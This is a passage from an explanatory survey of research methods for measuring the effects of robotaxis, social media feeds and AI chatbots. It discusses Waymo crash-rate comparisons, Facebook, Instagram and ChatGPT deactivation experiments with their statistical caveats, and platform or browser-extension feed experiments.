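Waymo adjusts the human figures in several ways. It uses police records from the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the human mileage total includes both cars' miles, so counting one crash would make people look about twice as safe as they are.

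The adjustment that matters most is for crashes that are never reported to the police. Waymo has to report even minor contact, whereas an estimated 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported. Waymo therefore multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.47. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The other two rows have no such correction, which if anything favours the human drivers.

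Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US road safety organisation, dealt with the same problem by adjusting the driverless count instead. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), they read the reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that "a reasonable person would have reported" to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes in their final sample met this test, including some doubtful ones. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring because one method raises the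 human count and the other lowers the driverless one, but both rely on the mileage that Waymo publishes.

Some differences remain between the robotaxi and human-driver data. Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out, so fewer people can be injured in a collision. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because its mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages. The baseline also covers everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo chose it to measure the change from the status quo, but a passenger deciding between a robotaxi and a sober friend's car needs a different comparison.

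A rate per mile doesn't measure the total effect on road injuries either, because robotaxis can add miles. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and no human driver would have covered the empty miles between fares. But with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi service would have to drive more than five times as many miles as it replaced to cause more injury crashes overall.

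Other companies don't have to publish how far their cars drive, so there is no crash rate for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, such as the share that happen at junctions. This works for every company that files crash reports, but the mix would be the same if a company's cars had every type of crash twice as often.

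## What happens when people are paid to stop using a technology?

Researchers can measure how a technology affects its existing users by paying a randomly chosen group of them to stop using it for a while. They call this a deactivation experiment because participants in early versions deactivated their Facebook accounts. Random selection largely removes the confounding that weakens user surveys. The design also suits AI assistants, because so many people now use them that people new to them are getting hard to find.

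An experiment that came out in November 2026 appears to be the first of this kind on AI assistants. Regular ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 SD less lonely than users who gave it up for one day. Researchers had already faced most of the doubts about that result when they studied Facebook.

### How a deactivation experiment works

Researchers first recruit regular users, because giving up a technology would change little for someone who rarely uses it. They then ask how much they would have to pay each person to stop using it for a set time, and keep only those whose amount the study can afford.

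The researchers assign people to groups at random only after making the offer. If they assigned the groups first, people unwilling to quit would drop out of the treatment group but not the control group, and the two groups would no longer be alike.

During the break, researchers use software or the platform's records to check that people stay off the technology. At the end, everyone answers the same questions as at the start, and the researchers compare the groups as originally assigned. If the group assigned to quit ends up 0.1 SD less lonely than the other group, using the technology made people about 0.1 SD lonelier than they would have been during a break.

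The control group often quits too, but only for a day or a week. A control group that carried on as normal would know it was the control group, and might lose interest in the surveys. When everyone takes a break, it is harder for participants to guess what answers the researchers hope for. Both groups also have to shut down an account, so doing that can't explain a difference between them. But because both groups quit for a while, the experiment measures only the effect of the extra days.

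Asking for a price also limits who takes part. As with METR's software developers, the people who rely on the technology most may refuse.

### Facebook before the 2018 midterms

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for later work. The researchers showed advertisements to 1.9 million Facebook users and randomly assigned fewer than 3,000 of them. The main comparison covered about 1,600 people willing to give up Facebook for $102. The treatment group stayed off it for the four weeks before the November 2018 US midterm elections.

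Quitting freed about an hour a day. People reported spending less time online overall, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations (SD), while their knowledge of the news fell by about 0.19 SD and an index of political polarisation fell by about 0.16 SD. The drop in polarisation came mainly from changes in views on policy and from seeing less one-sided news, since dislike of the other party did not change significantly.

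Facebook seemed to leave people better informed, more divided and slightly less happy. Whether that adds up to harm depends on how much weight each outcome gets. The price people put on Facebook doesn't settle the matter, because some seem to have overestimated how much they would miss it. After the experiment, those who had quit used Facebook less and asked for less money to give it up again.

### The 2020 election experiments

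Two years later Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a far larger pair of experiments. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and the text. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, found that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, while those who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD better.

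According to the working-paper version of Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), Meta put invitations at the top of the news feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. The main analysis covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for $25 a week. A randomly chosen 27% were offered $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest, the control group, were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week. The final survey asked how people had felt over the past four weeks, so it didn't cover the control group's week off.

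According to Meta's records, about 90% of the control group used the platform on a typical day over the last five weeks, compared with 15% to 20% of those paid to stay away. The figures of 0.060 and 0.041 SD include a correction for people who logged back in. Without it, they would be about 0.052 and 0.037.

These effects are small. On a bell curve, leaving Facebook would move someone from the middle of the population to the 52.4th percentile, and leaving Instagram to the 51.6th. Psychological interventions such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, according to a review of 419 trials that Allcott and colleagues use for comparison.

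The Instagram result is also less certain. Before adjustment, its p-value is 0.016, meaning that if Instagram had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 1.6% of the time. But the project tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and about three of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After Allcott and colleagues adjusted for this, the Instagram p-value rose to 0.14, above the threshold they had set in advance. The adjusted Facebook p-value was 0.002.

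Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram (0.111 SD), and no other group gained even half as much. This fits a common worry about Instagram, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.062).

About a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phone use. Among them, people who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day but spent only 9 minutes less on their phones, because they moved to other apps. Those who left Instagram moved all of their 20 minutes to other apps. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, rather than with time offline. In 2018, when researchers had only people's own reports of how they spent their time, much more of it had seemed to move offline.

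The fall in polarisation did not recur in 2020. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper on the same participants, found that leaving either platform had little or no effect on people's political views, their opinion of the opposing party or their beliefs about claims of election fraud. The 2020 sample was more than ten times larger than the 2018 one, which makes it the better guide. But 2020 was a pandemic year with a presidential election, and Facebook may have changed since 2018, so the earlier result wasn't necessarily a fluke.

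### Two weeks without AI assistants

Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, gave two reasons for trying this design on AI (Dolan, 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*). Earlier research, including some of her own, had concentrated on AI companionship, which is a small share of what people do with AI assistants. Many experiments had also studied what happens when people start using AI, but she wanted to study sustained use.

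For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and ended up with 625. All of them had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month, and would give up AI for $40 a week. They mostly used it for practical things. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

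The treatment group of 306 people was asked to give up AI assistants for 14 days in exchange for $80. The control group of 319 was asked to give them up for one day in exchange for $5.71. Everyone installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI services and checked their ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The extension could not detect someone using a rival assistant on a phone, so the researchers also asked participants whether they had. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the treatment group abstained for the full two weeks and 92% of the control group for their one day.

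These are the main differences between the groups:

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the break | −0.10 SD | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after it ended | −0.16 SD | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD | No |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 SD | No |
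| Time spent working | −0.05 SD | No |
| Emotional state two weeks after the break | +0.08 SD | No |

Emotional state did not change significantly during the break either. The average difference in time spent socialising could be due to chance, but it grew day by day, and this trend was statistically significant.

Zhao and colleagues think the explanation is displacement. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may call her mother, and someone who can't brainstorm with it may ask a colleague, so both end up talking to people without setting out to be sociable. When the researchers asked people in the treatment group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers explicitly mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Overall, 41.5% of answers described improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a decline or mixed changes.

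A further analysis attributed part of the fall in loneliness to changes in people's social lives a week into the break. People who were socialising more and enjoying it more by then tended to be less lonely at the end. But nobody randomly assigned people to socialise. An easier week at work, for example, could have led someone both to see more friends and to feel less lonely. This part of the argument is therefore as open to confounding as a survey.

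The effect of stopping was about the same however much time people normally spent with AI each day, although the heaviest users might have gained most if AI use crowds out human contact. The effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. That is possible, but people who signed up early probably also differ in other ways from those who joined later.

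### When one group drops out more than the other

At the end of the two weeks, 263 of the 306 people in the treatment group (85.9%) completed the survey, compared with 237 of the 319 in the control group (74.3%). The one-day break was meant to prevent this kind of unequal attrition. The most likely reason it failed is that the treatment group had $80 at stake and the control group had $5.71.

Unequal attrition can make a treatment seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that giving up AI does nothing for loneliness, but that people whose social lives are improving get too busy for surveys unless $80 depends on it. The control group would lose those people and the treatment group would keep them, so giving up AI would seem to reduce loneliness. Comparing each person with their own starting score doesn't solve this, because the people who left may have been changing differently from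 those who stayed.

Zhao and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes they can predict the missing answers, on average, from the information they have. In 2009, the economist David Lee published a more cautious method that calculates how large or small the effect could be if the dropouts were as unusual as possible.

Lee's method assumes that being in the treatment group can keep someone in the study but never drive her out. Of every 1,000 people assigned to the long break, then, 859 finish, and 743 of those would also have finished in the control group. The remaining 116 finished only because they were in the treatment group. As a share of the treatment group's finishers, they make up

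$$\frac{0.859-0.743}{0.859}\approx 0.136$$

or about 36 of the 263 people. Nobody knows which 36. So the analyst first removes the 36 loneliest people and compares the rest with the control group, then puts them back, removes the 36 least lonely and compares again. For people who would have finished in either group, the true effect lies between the two answers, apart from ordinary sampling error.

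If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing 13.6% of them from one end moves the average by about 0.25 SD, so an estimate of −0.10 would have bounds of roughly −0.35 and +0.15. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start narrows this range. If we assume a correlation of 0.8 between starting and final scores, the bounds would be about −0.25 and +0.05, which still include zero.

That doesn't make an effect of zero likely. For attrition alone to explain the whole effect, those 36 people would have to be about 0.73 SD less lonely than the other finishers after adjusting for their starting scores, and it's hard to see why dropouts would differ by that much. The assumption behind the bounds may also be wrong, because two weeks without AI could have led some people to quit the study.

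Dropout was more even in the 2020 experiments. The people paid to stay away were only about two percentage points more likely to finish than the control group, so Lee's method removes about 2% of them. Even with the worst-case assumption, Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook improved emotional state. For Instagram, the bounds excluded zero for happiness but not for the whole emotional state index.

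### Looking for a small effect with 625 people

Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD or more, and found one of 0.1. The chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, is its statistical power. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, an 80% chance at the usual 5% threshold requires about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group, where $d$ is the effect in SD. An effect of 0.3 SD needs about 175 people per group, compared with the roughly 1,600 given earlier for 0.1 SD. An effect of 0.06 SD, the size of the Facebook effect, needs about 4,360. An effect a third as large needs nine times as many people.

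With about 250 finishers in each group, simply comparing final scores would have had only a 20% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 SD. The researchers raised that chance by surveying people several times and adjusting for their starting scores. Judging from the p-value of 0.028, their margin of error was about 0.09 SD either way, which would put the chance at around 60%. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19 SD.

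Low power tends to inflate positive results, but it doesn't make them false, because a small study has to pass the same significance threshold as a large one. With this margin of error, only estimates beyond about 0.09 SD count as significant. If the true effect were 0.06 SD, a study like this would reach significance about a quarter of the time, and the significant estimates would average nearly 0.12 SD, almost double the true effect.

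Early experiments may also have overstated the effect of giving up social media. Allcott and colleagues collected seven earlier experiments in which people gave it up for at least a week, and found a weighted average effect of 0.11 SD. The largest effect, 0.47 SD, came from a study of 140 people. The two very large experiments that followed found effects of 0.060 and 0.041 SD. The studies also differed in other ways, including which platforms people gave up and for how long. Still, a larger repeat of the AI experiment would probably find an effect on loneliness smaller than 0.10 SD.

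Low power also makes it hard to learn anything from the outcomes that showed no clear change. Two weeks after the AI break, the treatment group's emotional state was 0.076 SD better than the control group's. That is larger than the improvement from leaving Facebook, but in a study of this size it could easily be noise. The data fit anything from a worsening of 0.07 SD to an improvement of 0.22 SD in emotional state, and anything from a fall of 0.20 SD to a rise of 0.11 SD in working time. So the experiment gives little reason to think that AI has no effect on mood, or that people get through their work just as quickly without it.

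### A changed plan and self-reported answers

Before the experiment, Zhao and colleagues registered a plan to compare people's scores at the end of the break, adjusted for their scores at the start. In the paper, they instead average scores over all the surveys during the break and also adjust for demographic characteristics. The new analysis uses more of the data, and there are good reasons to prefer it. But researchers who depart from their plan can choose among several reasonable analyses, and they may settle, even unintentionally, on one that gives a clear result.

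The researchers disclosed the change and checked it with an analysis close to the original plan, giving extra weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out. The estimates were similar in size and in the same direction, which is reassuring about the size of the effect. The planned analysis might still not have been statistically significant, because a less precise method can give the same estimate with a wider margin of error.

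The p-value of 0.028 is also not corrected for multiple tests. Zhao and colleagues had registered loneliness and emotional state as two separate predictions, and only loneliness changed significantly. The simplest correction for two tests doubles the p-value to 0.056, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. Statisticians disagree about whether predictions registered in advance need this correction, but the loneliness result is not strong, because it is significant only without the correction.

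Loneliness, social support and time with friends were all self-reported, and participants knew they were being paid to give up AI. Someone who has gone two weeks without ChatGPT may want to believe it helped. People in the control group, who quit for a day, share some of that wish, but probably less of it. However, enthusiasm for the break alone would presumably have led people to report feeling happier too, and on average they did not report a clear improvement in mood.

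One result is a reason to be careful with self-reports. Two weeks after the break, the treatment group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group, a difference of 0.43 SD. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. Some people may have cut back on other assistants, and the records cover only about half the sample. Or people may have overestimated how much they had changed their habits.

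This also makes the follow-up result on loneliness harder to interpret. The effect was 0.16 SD two weeks after the break, compared with 0.10 SD during it, although people could use AI again. A lasting effect would make sense if they had really cut back or had kept asking friends for help, but it is harder to explain if their AI use was back to normal. The two figures are close enough that the apparent increase could be due to chance. Attrition also remained unequal, with 76% of the treatment group and 66% of the control group answering the follow-up survey.

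A research grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants. Zhao and colleagues say they had decided to study ChatGPT before they got the money, and that OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The finding is unflattering to ChatGPT, so the funding gives little reason to doubt it.

### Why quitting is not the reverse of starting

Suppose a woman who used to ask her colleagues for help several times a day began asking ChatGPT instead in 2023. By 2026 they have stopped dropping by her desk, two of them have left, and she hasn't got to know their replacements. If she gives up ChatGPT for two weeks, she may ask her colleagues a few more questions, but she won't recover the three years of contact she missed. The experiment would therefore underestimate how much adopting ChatGPT affected her.

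The error can also go the other way. Because a short break is a novelty, someone who has just lost her usual source of help may make a special effort to see people, but not keep it up for a year. Or she may struggle at work because she has forgotten how she used to manage without AI, a problem she wouldn't have had if she had never started using it. In the AI experiment, the gap in social contact was still growing when the two weeks ended, so it is unclear whether it would have kept growing, levelled off or faded.

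Trials that assign people to start using a chatbot come closer to measuring the effect of adoption, but they usually last only a few weeks. They will also get harder to run as the number of people who have never used AI shrinks, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues expect researchers to rely more on deactivation.

Paying a few hundred scattered people to quit does not recreate a world without AI. Their friends and colleagues still have ChatGPT, and may find it odd to be asked for something like a recipe. If everyone stopped at once, people might ask each other for help much more often, or they might find that nobody had time to give it.

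## What do experiments run inside a platform show?

A company can change its service for a random set of users without asking anybody to quit. Its software randomly assigns each account to a new version or the old one. The Twitter experiments on notifications and timelines described earlier worked this way.

A platform-randomised study avoids some of the problems of deactivation studies. Heavy users have no reason to refuse, because they keep the service. Many participants won't notice that anything has changed, so they can't easily guess what answers the researchers want. The company already records what people do, and a study that includes millions of them can detect differences far smaller than 0.1 SD.

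The drawback is that such a study compares one version with another, not the service with its absence. Let $Y(A)$ and $Y(B)$ be a user's loneliness with versions A and B of a chatbot, and $Y(0)$ her loneliness without it. The difference between the two versions' effects is

$$\{Y(B)-Y(0)\}-\{Y(A)-Y(0)\}=Y(B)-Y(A)$$

When an experiment compares two versions of a chatbot, the outcome without the chatbot cancels out. If version A makes people 0.10 SD lonelier than they would be without it and version B makes them 0.12 SD lonelier, the difference between the versions is 0.02 SD. The difference is the same if A makes people 0.10 SD less lonely and B makes them 0.08 SD less lonely. In both cases the company learns that A is better, but not whether its chatbot makes people more or less lonely than they would be without it.

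### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known studies of this kind come from the 2020 US election project that also produced the Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiments. From late September to late December 2020, Meta and outside academics altered the feeds of users who had agreed to take part.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested the ranking algorithm with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. They gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top, and left the others with the usual algorithmic one. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), people with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time a day on the platform than the average monthly user, and people with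 the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time on the platform by about a fifth. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that some people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

The chronological feed also changed what people saw. On Facebook, it contained 43% less uncivil content but 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. Yet it did not significantly change users' political knowledge, how far apart they were on the issues or their hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation).

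Another experiment removed every reshared post from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and political news by more than half. Polarisation again did not change significantly, but people knew less about the news. Guess's explanation, quoted in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), is that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. The loss of knowledge is clear within the sample, but according to a summary of *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), it may not generalise to all users.

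Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, they gave the treatment group feeds that ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The average user in the control group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average user in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed significantly, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero.

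These results are precise, so three months of any one of these changes on Facebook would probably not have made Americans noticeably less polarised that autumn. The results are much weaker evidence that Facebook had not already polarised people. Nyhan and colleagues say that their experiment can't capture the effects of years of earlier use. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they point out that an increase might have had a larger effect.

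Interference is a problem too. People with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose feeds were algorithmic, and those friends may have been sharing what the algorithm had shown them.

### When the baseline changes during the experiment

The control group in these experiments had Facebook's standard feed. Around the election that autumn, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to that feed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, but Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) drew attention to them in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*

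Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from the election until early March 2021. They argue that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation, when some of the protection came from emergency measures that Meta later withdrew.

Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the algorithmic feed and about 4.4% of the chronological one, which is 68.8% more. If the emergency measures cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been roughly 3.4% without them. The algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but 22% less instead of 41% less.

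The true correction could be smaller, because the experiment had been running for almost six weeks before the election. It could also be larger, because false claims about the election probably surged at the same time and hid some of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Random assignment still makes their comparison fair, but the comparison is with Facebook's feed during an emergency. If the normal algorithm makes people more hostile and the emergency version does so less, an experiment in late 2020 could find no effect.

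### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All three of the 2020 experiments took something away from people who had been using Facebook or Instagram for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and removing an algorithmic feed. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. That summer, without X's help, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

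About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among them, those assigned to switch to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those assigned to keep the chronological one, on an index of views about policy and current events. For example, 25% of those assigned to switch considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those assigned to stay. Those assigned to switch were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky.

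Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on political views. If switching it off had undone the effect of switching it on, their index would have moved 0.12 SD in the liberal direction. It moved 0.02 SD in the conservative direction, and the p-value suggests a plausible range of 0.03 SD more liberal to 0.06 SD more conservative. That range excludes a 0.12 SD liberal shift, so the asymmetry is real and not just the result of one estimate passing the significance threshold and the other narrowly missing it. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

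Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. A chronological feed contains posts from every account a person follows, so the activists' posts would still appear after a user switched the algorithm off. To check this, the researchers examined what participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had not.

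Another explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and people who want control over what they read may also react differently when they lose it. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. The algorithm was the default, so many of the people who switched it on had presumably seen it before, and the experiment does not measure a first encounter with it.

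Even so, the result limits how much we can conclude from the Facebook experiments. Removing a feature can make no difference because the feature never had an effect, or because its effect continues after the feature is gone. Similarly, if a company removed its chatbot's memory of past conversations for randomly chosen users and they became no less attached to the chatbot, the memory might still be the reason they had become attached.

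### Experiments without the company's help

X offered a setting that researchers could assign people to use. When a platform has no such setting, researchers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that alters web pages before the user sees them. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to doing this on social media.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension on X in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. Whenever a participant opened the algorithmic feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition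 to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these counted as polarising. The server then returned the posts in a new order. Loading the feed took about three seconds longer than usual, and the researchers imposed the same delay on the control groups.

After three days without any changes, the treatment lasted a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the treatment group had polarising posts moved far down the feed, which cut their exposure by 91%. In a separate experiment with 529 people, the treatment group saw 23% more of these posts than the control group. All participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

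| Treatment | Change in warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer polarising posts | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More polarising posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Northeastern University reports that the effects in the version published in *Science* in 2025 were about 2 points in each direction. Each result alone would be fairly weak evidence, since both intervals come close to zero, but together they are more convincing because chance would have to produce two errors in the predicted directions.

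Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years' growth in hostility between American parties. The final survey took place the day after the treatment ended, so we don't know whether the effect would last or build up. Participants who saw fewer polarising posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the final survey.

One possible reason this experiment reduced hostility, when the much larger ones on Facebook did not, is that it targeted the posts most likely to cause it. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. Another possible reason is that participants saw far more politics on X. Posts about politics or social issues made up 32% of what they saw before the treatment, while political content made up 13.5% of the average participant's Facebook feed in 2020. The X figure was higher partly because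 the researchers had screened out people who saw hardly any such posts.

### Randomising each search

Extensions can also randomise each visit to a website instead of each person. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt studied how much traffic a search engine can redirect by changing the order of its results. This question was central to the case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service.

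Each time a participant searched, their extension, Powermeter, randomly chose whether to leave the page unchanged, swap two results or hide the advertisements. It made the change in about 40 milliseconds, before the page became visible, and showed the same arrangement if someone repeated a search. The researchers collected about 57,000 clicks from only 85 participants in five months.

On Google, the top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when Powermeter moved it down to second. It lost 44% of its clicks, although it was equally relevant in both positions. Moving it down to third reduced its clicks by more than 60%.

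The method is efficient because each person serves as her own control group hundreds of times. It works only if the way one search's results are arranged doesn't affect what she does in the next search. The researchers kept their changes small so that participants wouldn't notice worse results and lose trust in the search engine. The assumption is reasonable for clicks, but it would fail for loneliness or political views. If someone's chatbot were warm on Monday and cold on Tuesday, Monday's effect on her loneliness would carry over into Tuesday. Studies of slow effects like these must keep each person on one version throughout, so they need many more people.

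The researchers had also approached the 85 participants personally, so the estimate from their clicks is precise for them but may not be for everyone who uses Google. The Commission's decision reported an effect of similar size in the UK for a result that moved down two places, which is some reassurance.

### Four weeks with different versions of ChatGPT

The best-known trial comparing chatbot versions for their effects on loneliness is by Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person got one of three versions: text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Each was also asked to talk about anything, a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for), or a set impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology). This made nine conditions,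 with about 109 people in each.

The assigned conditions had no significant overall effects, but the March 2025 version of the paper reports some differences. For example, people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely at the end than people assigned to text, by about 0.05 SD at most. These differences come from a model that compares people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, which is a questionable comparison.

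The conditions affected how long people talked, which averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. Someone who spent six minutes a day with the engaging voice was therefore typical of her group, while someone who spent six minutes typing was unusually keen. Comparing people who spent the same amount of time brings back the confounding that random assignment had removed. It also hides part of the effect if the engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking for longer. Comparing everyone assigned to each version, however long they used it, is a better way to learn what happens when a company gives people a voice instead of text.

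People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting scores. But the trial didn't randomly assign how much time people spent with it, so this part of the study can't establish that heavier use caused these outcomes. The same limit applies to OpenAI's companion analysis of how people use ChatGPT, which supplied the trial's methods for detecting emotional cues and estimating usage time.

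Across all nine conditions, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that the holidays or the season could explain this, because no group went without the chatbot. Comparing the nine conditions with one another can't show whether using the chatbot caused either change.

Adding a group without AI would not have been simple either, because almost half the participants already used ChatGPT's text version at least a few times a week and would have had to stop if assigned to that group. Participants also used the chatbot only briefly, for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, whereas everyone in the two-week AI deactivation experiment normally used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

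A company could get closer to an answer by randomising how much people use its chatbot. For example, it could suggest a break after 20 minutes to a random half of its users. If the suggestion cut their use by 10 minutes a day and reduced their loneliness, the company could use the earlier correction for non-compliance to estimate the effect per minute, under the same assumptions. But the estimate would apply only to minutes that people are willing to give up when the chatbot suggests a break, and these are probably not the minutes that matter most to someone who depends on the chatbot.

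### Who can run these experiments?

A company can run such an experiment whenever it likes and doesn't have to publish the result. Outside researchers usually have to either work with the company or find a method that doesn't need its cooperation.

Working with Meta gave the academics in the 2020 project large samples and exact records of what people saw. The academics proposed the research questions, which Meta could reject only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and Meta could not block the results. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the professor appointed to observe the project, still concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the academics' independence. Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. The academics registered their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register its changes to the feed. Bagchi and colleagues say that the public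 still doesn't know when most of the 63 emergency changes took place or exactly what they did. They also worry that a company could temporarily improve its algorithm if it knows researchers are studying it.

Researchers who work independently avoid that dependence but lose precision. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and their sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably. Piccardi and colleagues could not access all of X's posts, so they took the extra polarising posts they inserted from other participants' feeds. They also had to ask participants to use X only through its website, because the extension did not work in the phone app.

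Chatbots are probably even harder for outsiders to experiment on. A feed contains many posts that an extension can reorder, but a chatbot gives one answer, so the researcher would have to rewrite it or add instructions to the user's question. Researchers can instead build their own chatbot on a rented model and randomise its behaviour freely, but participants would then use an unfamiliar product without their past conversations.

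Bagchi and colleagues think that laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act could help outsiders audit social media platforms, if governments enforce them properly. Meanwhile, X and Reddit have restricted access to their data, and by 2024 Meta had gone two years without updating the data that Bagchi and colleagues used. More data would make it easier to notice when a company changes its algorithm during a study. But a right to see data would not let researchers choose which users get which version of a platform. Without random assignment, even excellent records would leave them with the confounding that made the standard methods fail on Twitter.

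## What can bans, staggered launches and shutdowns show?

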